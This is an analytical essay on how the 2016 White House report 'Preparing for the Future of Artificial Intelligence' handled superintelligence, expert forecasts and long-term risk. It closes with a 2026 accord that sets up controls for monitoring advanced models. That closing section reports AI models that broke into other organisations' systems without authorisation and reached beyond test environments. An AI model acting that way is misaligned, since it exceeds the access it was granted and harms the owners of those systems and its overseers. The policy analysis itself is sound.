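# How the 2016 White House report on artificial intelligence treated superintelligence and long-term risk

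## What the 2016 report was and what it said about superintelligence

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is a United States government report on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Barack Obama's White House released on 12 October 2016. Its subjects include self-driving cars, drones, biased sentencing software, jobs, research funding and autonomous weapons, and most of it concerns technology that already existed or was close at hand. Fewer than two of its pages discuss what the government should do about the more speculative possibility that machines will one day far exceed people in intelligence. The committee responsible for the report concluded that long-term concerns of this kind "should have little impact on current policy."

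### Who wrote it and what force it had

The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence wrote the report. It was formed in May 2016 within the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which the executive branch uses to coordinate science and technology policy across federal agencies. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) manages the council. Ed Felten, a deputy U.S. chief technology officer at OSTP, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired the subcommittee. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from seven offices of the president's staff.

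The council's Committee on Technology then reviewed the text and concurred with it. The judgment on superintelligence is therefore the official assessment of a federal body, and readers can hold the Committee to it. They could not do so if the subcommittee had only summarised what outside experts told it.

Outsiders did have a say beforehand. Felten announced four public workshops at the start of May, in a post that appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). His worries there were jobs, safety, regulation and the difficulty of predicting how complex systems will behave. Superintelligence does not come up, and he described the AI of the day as "confined to narrow, specific tasks." OSTP later added a fifth workshop. The one closest to the present subject, on safety and control, took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June. OSTP also issued a Request for Information,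 a public call for comments, and Felten and Lyons (2016) counted 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. (Terah Lyons was the subcommittee's executive secretary.)

The report ends with 23 recommendations for what federal agencies, and sometimes industry, universities or professional societies, "should" do. The recommendations were advice, so they created no legal duties and appropriated no money. The White House quickly followed some of the advice that was in effect addressed to itself. Recommendation 15 was for a study of automation and jobs by the end of the year, and the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on 20 December. But Obama had only a hundred days left in office when the report came out in October, so work that needed years would fall to his successors.

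None of the 23 recommendations mentions superintelligence or human-level AI. The closest are three about watching for technical milestones and one about funding basic and long-term research.

### Why the subject was on the table

The federal committee wrote about superintelligence largely because of a book, *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). Bostrom argued that people dominate other animals because of their brains, so machines with better brains than ours could become very powerful. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and our fate might come to depend on machines in the same way. Bostrom thought humanity's one advantage was that it moves first and may be able to set the starting conditions.

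Miles Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had enthusiastically recommended Bostrom's book, and complained that people were widely misdescribing what Bostrom and his endorsers had claimed. Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, had by then become the most outspoken person on the subject. Dan Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that Musk had warned an MIT symposium that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and called for an international framework to oversee it.

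AI was improving faster than experts had expected. On one popular test of image recognition, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, while people get about 5 percent wrong. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), said the milestone came a decade ahead of schedule. Go has far too many possible positions for a program to win by brute calculation. Fortune (2016) reported that Go masters think the game takes creativity and intuition.

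In *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, the computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017) attributed public concern to the recent successes of machine learning and to the worry that a general machine intelligence would overtake and supplant people. AlphaGo could play only Go. The Committee's reasoning starts from this limitation, which is easy to overlook when moving from the successes of machine learning to the worry about general intelligence.

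### The passage on pages 7 and 8

The passage opens by defining narrow AI as systems for specific applications, such as playing strategic games, translating languages, driving cars or recognising images. It then defines general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "a notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks."

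This definition is demanding, because a program that beat every human expert at most kinds of mental work but failed badly at a few would not qualify. It is also based on behaviour, so the system has to act in an "apparently intelligent" way but need not really think or understand.

The National Science and Technology Council saw a "broad chasm" between Narrow and General AI, partly because researchers had spent decades trying to reach General AI by extending Narrow AI and had made little headway. Footnote 12 adds that Narrow AI was a set of separate problems rather than a single technique. Researchers attacked each problem with a common toolkit plus some algorithms for that problem alone, and nobody could "generalize" one of these solutions because too much of what made it work was specific to its task. The Committee also endorsed what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts,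 that General AI was at least decades away.

On page 8, the subcommittee considered what might happen if computers became more intelligent than people, and described the idea of an intelligence explosion, also known as the singularity. If people built an AI good enough at AI research to design a better AI than itself, the better one could design a still better one, and so on. If each round were quick and yielded a real improvement, machines would "quickly race far ahead of humans in intelligence." The subcommittee qualified this as something that "some predict" and that follows "in principle."

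The report does not formally define superintelligence. It uses the word to describe the machines that come out of this loop, in the usual sense of machine intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence in general, not only at one task. This goes well beyond General AI, which by the definition on page 7 need only match a person. The Committee combines the two terms in the phrase "super-intelligent General AI."

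In a two-sentence footnote on the intelligence explosion (footnote 15), the subcommittee wrote that it is "far from certain" that such explosive growth is likely, or even possible. Given what was known at the time, the subcommittee thought it plausible that machine intelligence would instead keep increasing gradually "even after surpassing human intelligence."

The doubt in the footnote is about speed. On the gradual path, machines still pass the human level and keep improving, so given enough time that path also leads to superintelligence. A slower approach might well be much safer because people would have more warning and more chances to correct mistakes, but the subcommittee did not make that argument. It described the dangers only as a possible result of an intelligence explosion and did not assess the gradual case separately.

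The subcommittee next described those dangers in a "dystopian vision" in which super-intelligent machines would exceed humanity's ability to understand or control them. If computers also controlled many critical systems, the result could be havoc, with people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst." The subcommittee added that this scenario had long been a subject of science fiction and that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to it. The passage doesn't name these leaders, but Musk is the obvious candidate.

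The subcommittee contrasted this with a "more positive view," which it attributed to many researchers. In that view, people develop intelligent systems that work well as helpers, assistants, trainers and teammates, and design them to operate safely and ethically.

The report treats the two views a little unevenly. It attributes the frightening view to science fiction and industry leaders and the hopeful one to researchers, without a citation for either. Page 8 doesn't mention that an academic philosopher had made the case for the frightening view in a book two years earlier. The two views are also compatible, since the first is about what happens if very capable machines escape control, while the second describes machines that people have successfully designed to be safe. Someone who holds the first view can agree that the second would be a good outcome and still ask how to achieve it.

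In a single paragraph, the Committee then concluded that worries about a distant superintelligence should have little effect on current government policy. Its reason was that the policies the federal government should adopt in the near to medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. To prepare for the "longer-term speculative risks," the Committee recommended attacking the less extreme risks already visible, such as those to security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges. It also asked practitioners in government and business to consider the long-term social and ethical questions that advances in AI raise, as well as the technical ones. It accepted that prudence calls for "some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but insisted that these concerns "should not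 be the main driver of public policy for AI."

The Committee was judging how much priority to give superintelligence, and it never called superintelligence impossible or the fears about it foolish. It hedged throughout ("little" impact, "almost exactly," "near-to-medium-term") and never specified the period in years, which makes the paragraph harder to refute than it first appears.

Readers differed in how much attention they gave the passage. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy summarised the report's concerns as privacy, fairness, safety and jobs, and left out superintelligence. MIRI, a non-profit institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, focused on the passage in its post *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

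### Four claims to test

The Committee's position combines four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. Three are in the passage itself. The fourth is about fifteen pages later, in a discussion of how to monitor progress in AI, but it belongs with the others because it determines what would happen if the Committee had misjudged the timing.

1. The forecast: General AI is at least decades away. This is a prediction about technology, and events can bear it out or overturn it.
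2. The same-policies claim: near-to-medium-term federal policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears are justified. This one is about government. The Committee did not list the policies it had compared, so the way to test it is to look for a measure that would be worth adopting if the fears are justified and a waste if they are not. The claim could fail even if the forecast is right, since some preparations take decades.
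3. The capacity claim: the best preparation for long-term risks is to tackle present ones while funding research on longer-term capabilities. It holds only so far as the later problems resemble the earlier ones, or as the people and institutions that deal with the earlier ones learn something they can use again. The research half of the claim also needs someone to pay for it.
4. The monitoring plan: the subcommittee should watch for milestones, meaning achievements that would signal a large advance or the approach of General AI, and report on them regularly to senior officials. Felten's announcement in May had already given it the job of watching. The plan works if officials can recognise a milestone when one arrives, and if somebody is still looking.

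## When the report expected general AI to arrive

The 2016 report contains four statements about when General AI might arrive, and they are hard to reconcile. One is in the cover letter, where John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the U.S. chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans" in the next 20 years, or by October 2036.

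The statement on page 7 that General AI is "at least decades" away includes no probability. The Committee on Technology endorsed it as the consensus of private-sector experts, but named none of them and cited no poll of them. In footnote 14, which is attached to the statement, the subcommittee put the range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. This makes the consensus look weaker, because 2030 was only 14 years away.

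On page 23, the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey of AI researchers as an example of useful forecasting work. According to the Council, half the respondents believed that General AI was at least 50 percent likely to arrive by 2040. The Council called these predictions "highly uncertain".

The cover letter and page 7 agree with each other if "decades" means at least two. The survey is the problem. Take the pattern of answers least favourable to an early date, in which half the respondents give exactly 50 percent and the other half give zero. The average is then

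½ × 50% + ½ × 0% = 25%.

Any other pattern gives a higher average. So the respondents, on average, put the chance at 25 percent or more by 2040, only four years after Holdren and Smith's deadline. Most people would not call a one-in-four chance "very unlikely." The survey may have asked about something easier than General AI, or the Committee may have had good reason to distrust it. Judging either possibility requires looking at the survey itself.

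### The survey behind page 23

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013 partly for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The poll asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." Müller and Bostrom avoided phrases like "artificial general intelligence" because they thought these would associate the questionnaire with particular camps.

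Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then picked the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of HLMI, or ticked "never." These were the median answers:

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
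| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

A straight line between the table's 10 percent and 50 percent dates gives a rough estimate for 2036. For all respondents, the line runs from 2022 to 2040 and gives about 41 percent. For the most-cited authors, it rises more slowly and gives about 28 percent. The true curves may not be straight, but they would have to fall far below these lines in 2036 to match "very unlikely."

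The Council reported the main result correctly. Müller and Bostrom's median left out seven people who ticked "never" for the 50 percent question, but including them changes the results only slightly. With them included, about 48 percent of respondents gave 2040 or earlier, and the minimum average falls from 25 percent to 24 percent.

The Council also loosely called the respondents "AI researchers," though only 107 of the 170 gave computer science as their main discipline, and 20 were philosophers. It reported that 80 percent of them believed human-level General AI would eventually arrive, a figure that does not appear in the survey paper. Two results in the paper come close to the remaining 20 percent. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 17.8 percent answered that no method ever would, and 16.5 percent ticked "never" for the year in which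 HLMI would be 90 percent likely. But someone who never expects to be 90 percent sure of HLMI may still think it will probably happen, and only 4.1 percent ticked "never" at the 50 percent mark. If the subcommittee took its figure from the 90 percent question, it made the respondents sound more doubtful than they were.

The Council also wrote that most respondents expected General AI to surpass humans eventually, which is roughly right. The median respondent saw a 75 percent chance that, if high-level machine intelligence was developed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that. The Council did not mention the survey's question about consequences. On average, respondents saw a 31 percent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad, and the most-cited authors saw a 21 percent chance.

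### Can a stricter definition or distrust of the survey explain the gap?

The Committee's General AI has to match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, while HLMI only has to manage most professions, so a machine could count as HLMI and still fall short of General AI. Such differences in wording can matter a great deal to a forecast. Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence." Of 123 respondents, 50 thought it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said never. If the Committee had that sort of machine in mind, a late date was an ordinary opinion among people at an AI conference.

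This explanation works better for page 7 than for the cover letter, because Holdren and Smith did not use the strict definition in the letter. Their sentence, the one that says "very unlikely", is about "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to" that of humans, which a machine could presumably have while failing at some cognitive tasks. HLMI is also harder to achieve than General AI in one respect, because many professions involve physical work and General AI requires only cognitive ability.

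There were good reasons to distrust the survey too. Fewer than a third of the people invited had replied. The biggest group of respondents, 72 of the 170, came from conferences for people who want AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence. Two of the groups came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and their members knew who was asking. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom worried about bias, so they pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Those answers didn't suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three are too few to show much.

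Still, excluding the AGI enthusiasts moves the 50 percent date only from 2040 to around 2050. Discarding the survey completely would leave expert opinion unknown, which would not show that General AI is very unlikely within 20 years, so the Committee needed its own reasons for the late date.

### The reasons for a late date

The report had several reasons for thinking General AI was far off. One was that researchers had made little progress from Narrow AI towards General AI in decades. On page 25, the National Science and Technology Council reported that leading researchers saw "no clear path toward General AI." Footnote 14 notes that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay humans at chess within ten years, but it took 40. Early forecasts about machine translation were also far too hopeful. The subcommittee ended the footnote by warning that it is "tempting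 but incorrect" to see a machine master one task and imagine that much broader abilities are close behind.

The record of failure is evidence, since by 2016 everyone who had said "not in the next 20 years" in any year up to 1996 had been right. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for the chance of a first success after a run of failures, gives a rough estimate of what to expect from 2016 onward. Sixty years had passed since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that introduced the term "artificial intelligence." If each year counts as one failed attempt, the chance that somebody succeeds in the next 20 years is 20/81, or about 25 percent.

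That is too generous, because the rule assumes a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. Starting from a 1 in 100 chance instead lowers the answer to about 11 percent, and starting from 1 in 300 lowers it to about 5 percent. So the long failure can support "very unlikely" only for someone who already thought the problem extremely hard. The calculation also treats every year alike. In its own history of AI, the subcommittee gives a reason not to, dating a new wave of progress to about 2010 and noting that the pace surprised the experts.

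Simon's forecast is a fair warning against optimism, but the subcommittee picked only forecasts that were too optimistic. Experts had also recently underestimated AI progress, most visibly in Go.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) separates goals that people can reach by steady hard work from goals that need a new idea. Managers can often predict quite well how long the hard work will take, but new ideas are much harder to schedule. The paper's comparison is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics that could be solved next year or stay open for another century. If General AI needs ideas that nobody has had, its date is very uncertain. It could arrive very late, but the lack of a clear path doesn't guarantee that.

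The warning about extrapolating from one task is sound, and a good reply to anyone who thought in 2016 that AlphaGo's success at Go meant General AI was near. But refuting a bad argument for an early date doesn't show that General AI will arrive late. The researchers whom Müller and Bostrom polled could have had different reasons for their answers.

### The track record of AI forecasts

The subcommittee acknowledged in footnote 45 that forecasts like these have a poor record. It cited a retrospective review of technology forecasts from the previous 50 years, which found that forecasts for more than ten years ahead "were rarely better than coin-flips." It also cited a review by Armstrong and colleagues of 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive, and reported that most of them put General AI within the next 20 years.

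That second description is slightly inaccurate. Armstrong and colleagues reported that over a third of the predictions clustered between 15 and 25 years ahead. Most may still have fallen within 20 years, if enough people expected AI even sooner, but the researchers did not report that.

Their other findings give more reason to doubt the experts. The predictions varied widely and showed no sign of converging over time. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts', so knowing the field made no visible difference. Armstrong and colleagues offered an explanation from earlier research on expert judgment, which shows that experts do well when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, but people who predict when AI will arrive may wait decades for feedback.

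Two of their case studies bear directly on the Committee's reasoning. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop were among the best-qualified people alive, but they were badly wrong to expect a significant advance from ten men working for two months. Dreyfus had no background in computing, but in 1965 he described a pattern of early success, grand claims and then unexpected difficulty, and he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade. The Committee could fairly cite his success in support of its caution, but that success also gives some reason to doubt a forecast that rests on expert consensus, as the Committee's did.

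The coin-flip claim also has weaknesses. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, a journal version of the same work, and found that only the method and the length of time ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, a researcher found only a few large studies of this kind and judged that all of them had many of the same limitations. The evidence on whether long-range forecasts are good or bad is therefore fairly thin.

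If the subcommittee was right about poor forecasting in footnote 45, the point applies to the cover letter as much as to Simon. Holdren and Smith were looking 20 years ahead, and "very unlikely" is a confident forecast over that period. Someone with poor forecasting skill should spread their expectations over a wider range of dates, including early ones. Suppose someone in 2016 had a best guess of 2060 and a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10 years. The chance of General AI by 2036 would be under 1 percent. With the same best guess but a standard deviation of 26 years, which is how widely the experts in the 2014 review differed, the chance rises to about 14 percent, even after excluding the part of the curve before 2016.

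### What forecasters have said since

Later evidence supports the Committee on one point. In 2016, a project led by Katja Grace began surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It has now published four rounds, most recently AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. Like Müller and Bostrom, the project uses the term "high-level machine intelligence," but its definition is much more demanding, because machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

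In the 2016 round of the survey, the combined forecast of 352 researchers gave a 50 percent chance of general AI by 2061, 45 years away. The results appeared in a journal in 2018, so the Committee could not have used that paper, but they suggest that its estimate of "at least decades" was close to the usual view in the field at the time.

Later survey rounds gave earlier dates. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, respondents in 2022 gave general AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2059. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 round and to 2042 in the newest one, conducted in December 2024. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the date moved 12 years earlier.

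The same researchers gave much later dates when asked about jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round they gave a 50 percent chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. In the newest round that date was 2098, which is 56 years later than their date for every task. This is strange, since a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job. Grace's team does not know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and ways of asking may explain part of it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an AI Impacts reanalysis of the 2023 data, found that people had quoted the earlier dates for tasks far more widely than the dates for occupations.

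Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. The worry is reasonable, because only 10 percent of those invited replied to the newest AI Impacts survey. But Grace's team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team draws its sample. It is not obvious whether this makes the dates too early or too late.

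A more recent panel gives somewhat later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records in April and May 2026. It asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

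The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters, as the institute calls its high-performing forecasters, said 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without the condition. Multiplying the figures together gives an overall chance among the experts that does not reach 50 percent until about 2057, though this is only approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers.

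The panel may be slow to adjust its forecasts. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success, but one system had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### The forecast for 2036

Holdren and Smith's 20-year forecast runs to October 2036, so it is not yet settled. "Very unlikely" is a fair description of what researchers said in 2023 about automating occupations, but a poor one of what they said about tasks. In that year's AI Impacts survey, they gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 28 percent for 2036. The same researchers did not expect the chance of every occupation being automated to reach 10 percent until 2037. The figure for the institute's experts falls in between, at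 under 20 percent.

These figures are opinions from the kind of expert whose record on this question is bad, and they can't show whether the cover letter was right. It may also be hard to tell when the forecast has failed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists. The poll is small, and its definition is easier to meet than the Committee's because it requires "a wide range" of intellectual tasks rather than the full range. But Holdren and Smith wrote only of broadly applicable intelligence comparable to that of humans, which is arguably nearer to the Cybernews definition than to the one on page 7. In the same poll, 52.4 percent thought that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, so the Committee's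 argument that nobody could see a clear path still has plenty of support.

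## The claim that policy should be the same whether or not the fears are justified

Forecasts of General AI are unreliable, so a government should look for policies that don't depend on them. The Committee on Technology thought near-to-medium-term policy should be "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified. If it was right, officials could work on self-driving cars and biased sentencing software without deciding whether Bostrom or his critics had the better argument.

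### The argument behind the claim

The Committee gave its conclusion without spelling out the reasoning. The most natural reconstruction has three premises:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. Work on present security, privacy and safety risks, together with research on longer-term capabilities, is worth doing whether or not the fears are justified.
3. Any measure that is worth taking only if the fears are justified can wait until the near-to-medium term is over.

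If all of this is true, the government should do nearly the same things now whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified, so it doesn't need to settle that disagreement.

The Committee stated the forecast on page 7 and recommended the work on present risks on page 8. It never wrote that everything else could wait, but its argument fails without that step. Two lists of policies can have many items in common while one contains something important that the other lacks. Sleep and good food are sensible for people with or without cancer, but people with cancer also need treatment. The forecast is the only reason the Committee gave for thinking that the extra items could wait, so its policy depended on the forecast.

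In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied to AI policy the legal notion of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. They proposed that researchers worried about near-term problems and those worried about long-term ones could cooperate on selected projects and keep their different outlooks. The Committee made a stronger claim. Stix and Maas left each group free to want further things that the other would find pointless, whereas the Committee thought there were hardly any such things for the government to do yet.

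### How much the Committee claimed

The paragraph on page 8 also contains a weaker statement, that concerns about superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI." Officials could accept this and still act on those concerns. Earthquakes are not the main driver of housing policy in California, but they have a large effect on its building codes. Someone who thought superintelligence was a serious danger could have agreed in 2016 that road safety, jobs and research should drive most federal AI policy, and also have wanted a separate programme for the danger. Even a policy that was "almost exactly the same" might include such a programme if it was small.

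Whether later events can refute the claim also depends on how long the Committee meant by "near-to-medium term". A five-year period would have ended in 2021, while a fifteen-year period would include the decisions that the US government made in 2026.

The Committee must have meant that even a government that knew the fears were justified would, for now, choose nearly the same policies. The claim could be read more weakly, to mean only that officials in 2016 did not know whether the fears were justified, and a government that can't tell two situations apart has to do the same thing in both. But this is true of every uncertain risk, including ones that deserve a lot of money, so it gives no reason to let a risk have "little impact."

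### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how much stronger this is. The figures are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything.

Suppose the government can buy extra measures aimed only at advanced AI, at a cost of *c* = 5. If the fears are justified, the expected loss from a catastrophe is *L* = 1,000. With the extra measures, 30 percent of that loss is avoidable. With present-risk policy alone, the avoidable share is *t*. If the fears are not justified, the extra measures achieve nothing. Writing *p* for the probability that the fears are justified, the extra measures are worth buying if

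*p* × (0.30 − *t*) × *L* > *c*.

| Probability that the fears are justified (*p*) | Share avoided by present-risk policy alone (*t*) | Expected benefit of the extras | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10 | Yes |
| 5% | 25% | 2.5 | No |
| 100% | 10% | 200 | Yes |
| 100% | 25% | 50 | Yes |

Suppose a government puts the probability that the fears are justified at 5 percent and thinks present-risk policy would remove most of the long-term risk, with *t* at 25 percent. It should not adopt the extra measures, because they cost 5 and have an expected benefit of only 2.5. If it learned that the fears were justified, the benefit would rise to 50 and it should adopt them at once. The best policy under uncertainty can therefore differ from the best policy once the fears are known to be justified. The Committee asserted that the policies are nearly the same even when the fears are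 known to be justified.

With these figures, a government at 5 percent can skip the extra measures as long as *t* is at least 20 percent. For a government that knows the fears are justified, *t* has to be at least 29.5 percent, which means that present-risk policy must achieve more than 98 percent of everything achievable. More expensive measures are easier to reject: if they cost 50, the threshold for that government falls to 25 percent. (How large *t* really is depends on how well work on present risks carries over to later ones, which is what the capacity claim is about.)

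The Committee could have argued only that the fears were improbable enough, and policy on present risks useful enough, that extra measures weren't worth taking in 2016. Many people would have found that reasonable. But this weaker version requires at least a rough estimate of *p*, the probability that the fears are justified, and people who disagree about superintelligence disagree about that probability. The stronger version is attractive because it doesn't depend on *p*.

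### The case for waiting

The illustration is unfair to the Committee in one way, because in it the government can adopt the extra measures only now or never. The best defence of the claim is that the government could adopt them later.

Return to the first row of the table, where the extra measures pass the test. Buying them now has an expected net benefit of 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose instead that the government waits 20 years, by which time everyone will know whether the fears are justified, and pays only if they are. The expected net benefit is then

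5% × (200 − 5) = 9.75.

Waiting is nearly twice as good, because 19 times out of 20 the government never spends the money. It also gives people time to design better measures. In 2016 the best-known AI systems played games and labelled photographs, and safety rules written for them might have suited later systems badly. So even officials who took superintelligence seriously had a respectable reason to hold back, provided that General AI was distant and would arrive with plenty of warning. This defence depends mostly on the words "near-to-medium term", because it accepts that the two lists of policies would eventually differ but holds that nothing on the longer list needs to be done yet.

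The defence assumes that the measures work just as well if delayed. If a 20-year delay halves their benefit, the value of waiting falls to 5% × (100 − 5) = 4.75, slightly less than the value of acting at once. A government that already knew the fears were justified would gain nothing by waiting for more information about them, so almost any serious loss of effectiveness would make acting at once the better choice.

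Long lead times are the most obvious reason late measures might work less well. International agreements are slow. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. Some respondents to OSTP's Request for Information made a similar point about research. In the responses MIRI collected, Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public money could help researchers work early on aligning AI with its users' values, rather than react after serious problems occurred. Andrew Critch of MIRI thought it made sense to start work immediately on a theory for reasoning about a super-intelligent machine before anyone ran it, "even in testing phases."

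The Committee also recommended research on longer-term capabilities, so these two responses don't refute it. They show that the Committee accepted the lead-time argument for research, but it gave no reason not to extend the argument to treaties, inspection or the training of officials.

Irreversible choices cause a similar problem. Once a company publishes the parameters of a trained model, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies. A government that waits to see whether such a model is dangerous can lose the chance to prevent its spread.

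The assumption of ample warning is also weaker than it looks. If progress is gradual, which the subcommittee thought plausible, waiting is fairly safe. But the claim that policy should be the same has to hold even if the fears are justified, and the fears on page 8 are about an intelligence explosion, in which progress would be fast. The case for waiting is therefore weakest if the fears are justified, which is also when it matters most.

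### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Later federal policy offers a way to test the claim. A counterexample would be a step that was a good idea but would have been a waste of effort if the fears were baseless. However, the Committee's claim was about what the government *should* do, so what a later government did can't prove or disprove it by itself.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most promising candidate, judging by its name. President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Musk, whose warnings had helped make superintelligence a public issue before 2016, signed for xAI.

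The name is misleading. On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition, but only Congress can change the one in the statute. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes the change as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image. "Super intelligence" in a 2026 federal document can therefore refer to a spam filter, and its use isn't evidence that anyone in the White House shares Bostrom's worries.

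The contents are more informative. The accord calls on companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
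- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

A person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could support all of these measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the passage on hacking, which might sound like a precaution against rebellious machines, to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. Present security risks are enough to justify the measures, as the Committee would have predicted.

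The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Someone who believed that a badly designed model might end in human extinction would probably want both, along with some power to stop a company from continuing, and if the fears were justified, these missing measures might be the ones that mattered.

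Another reason the accord is weak support for the same-policies claim is that Trump opposed regulation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology. An administration with his view would probably have produced a similar document whatever the merits of stronger measures.

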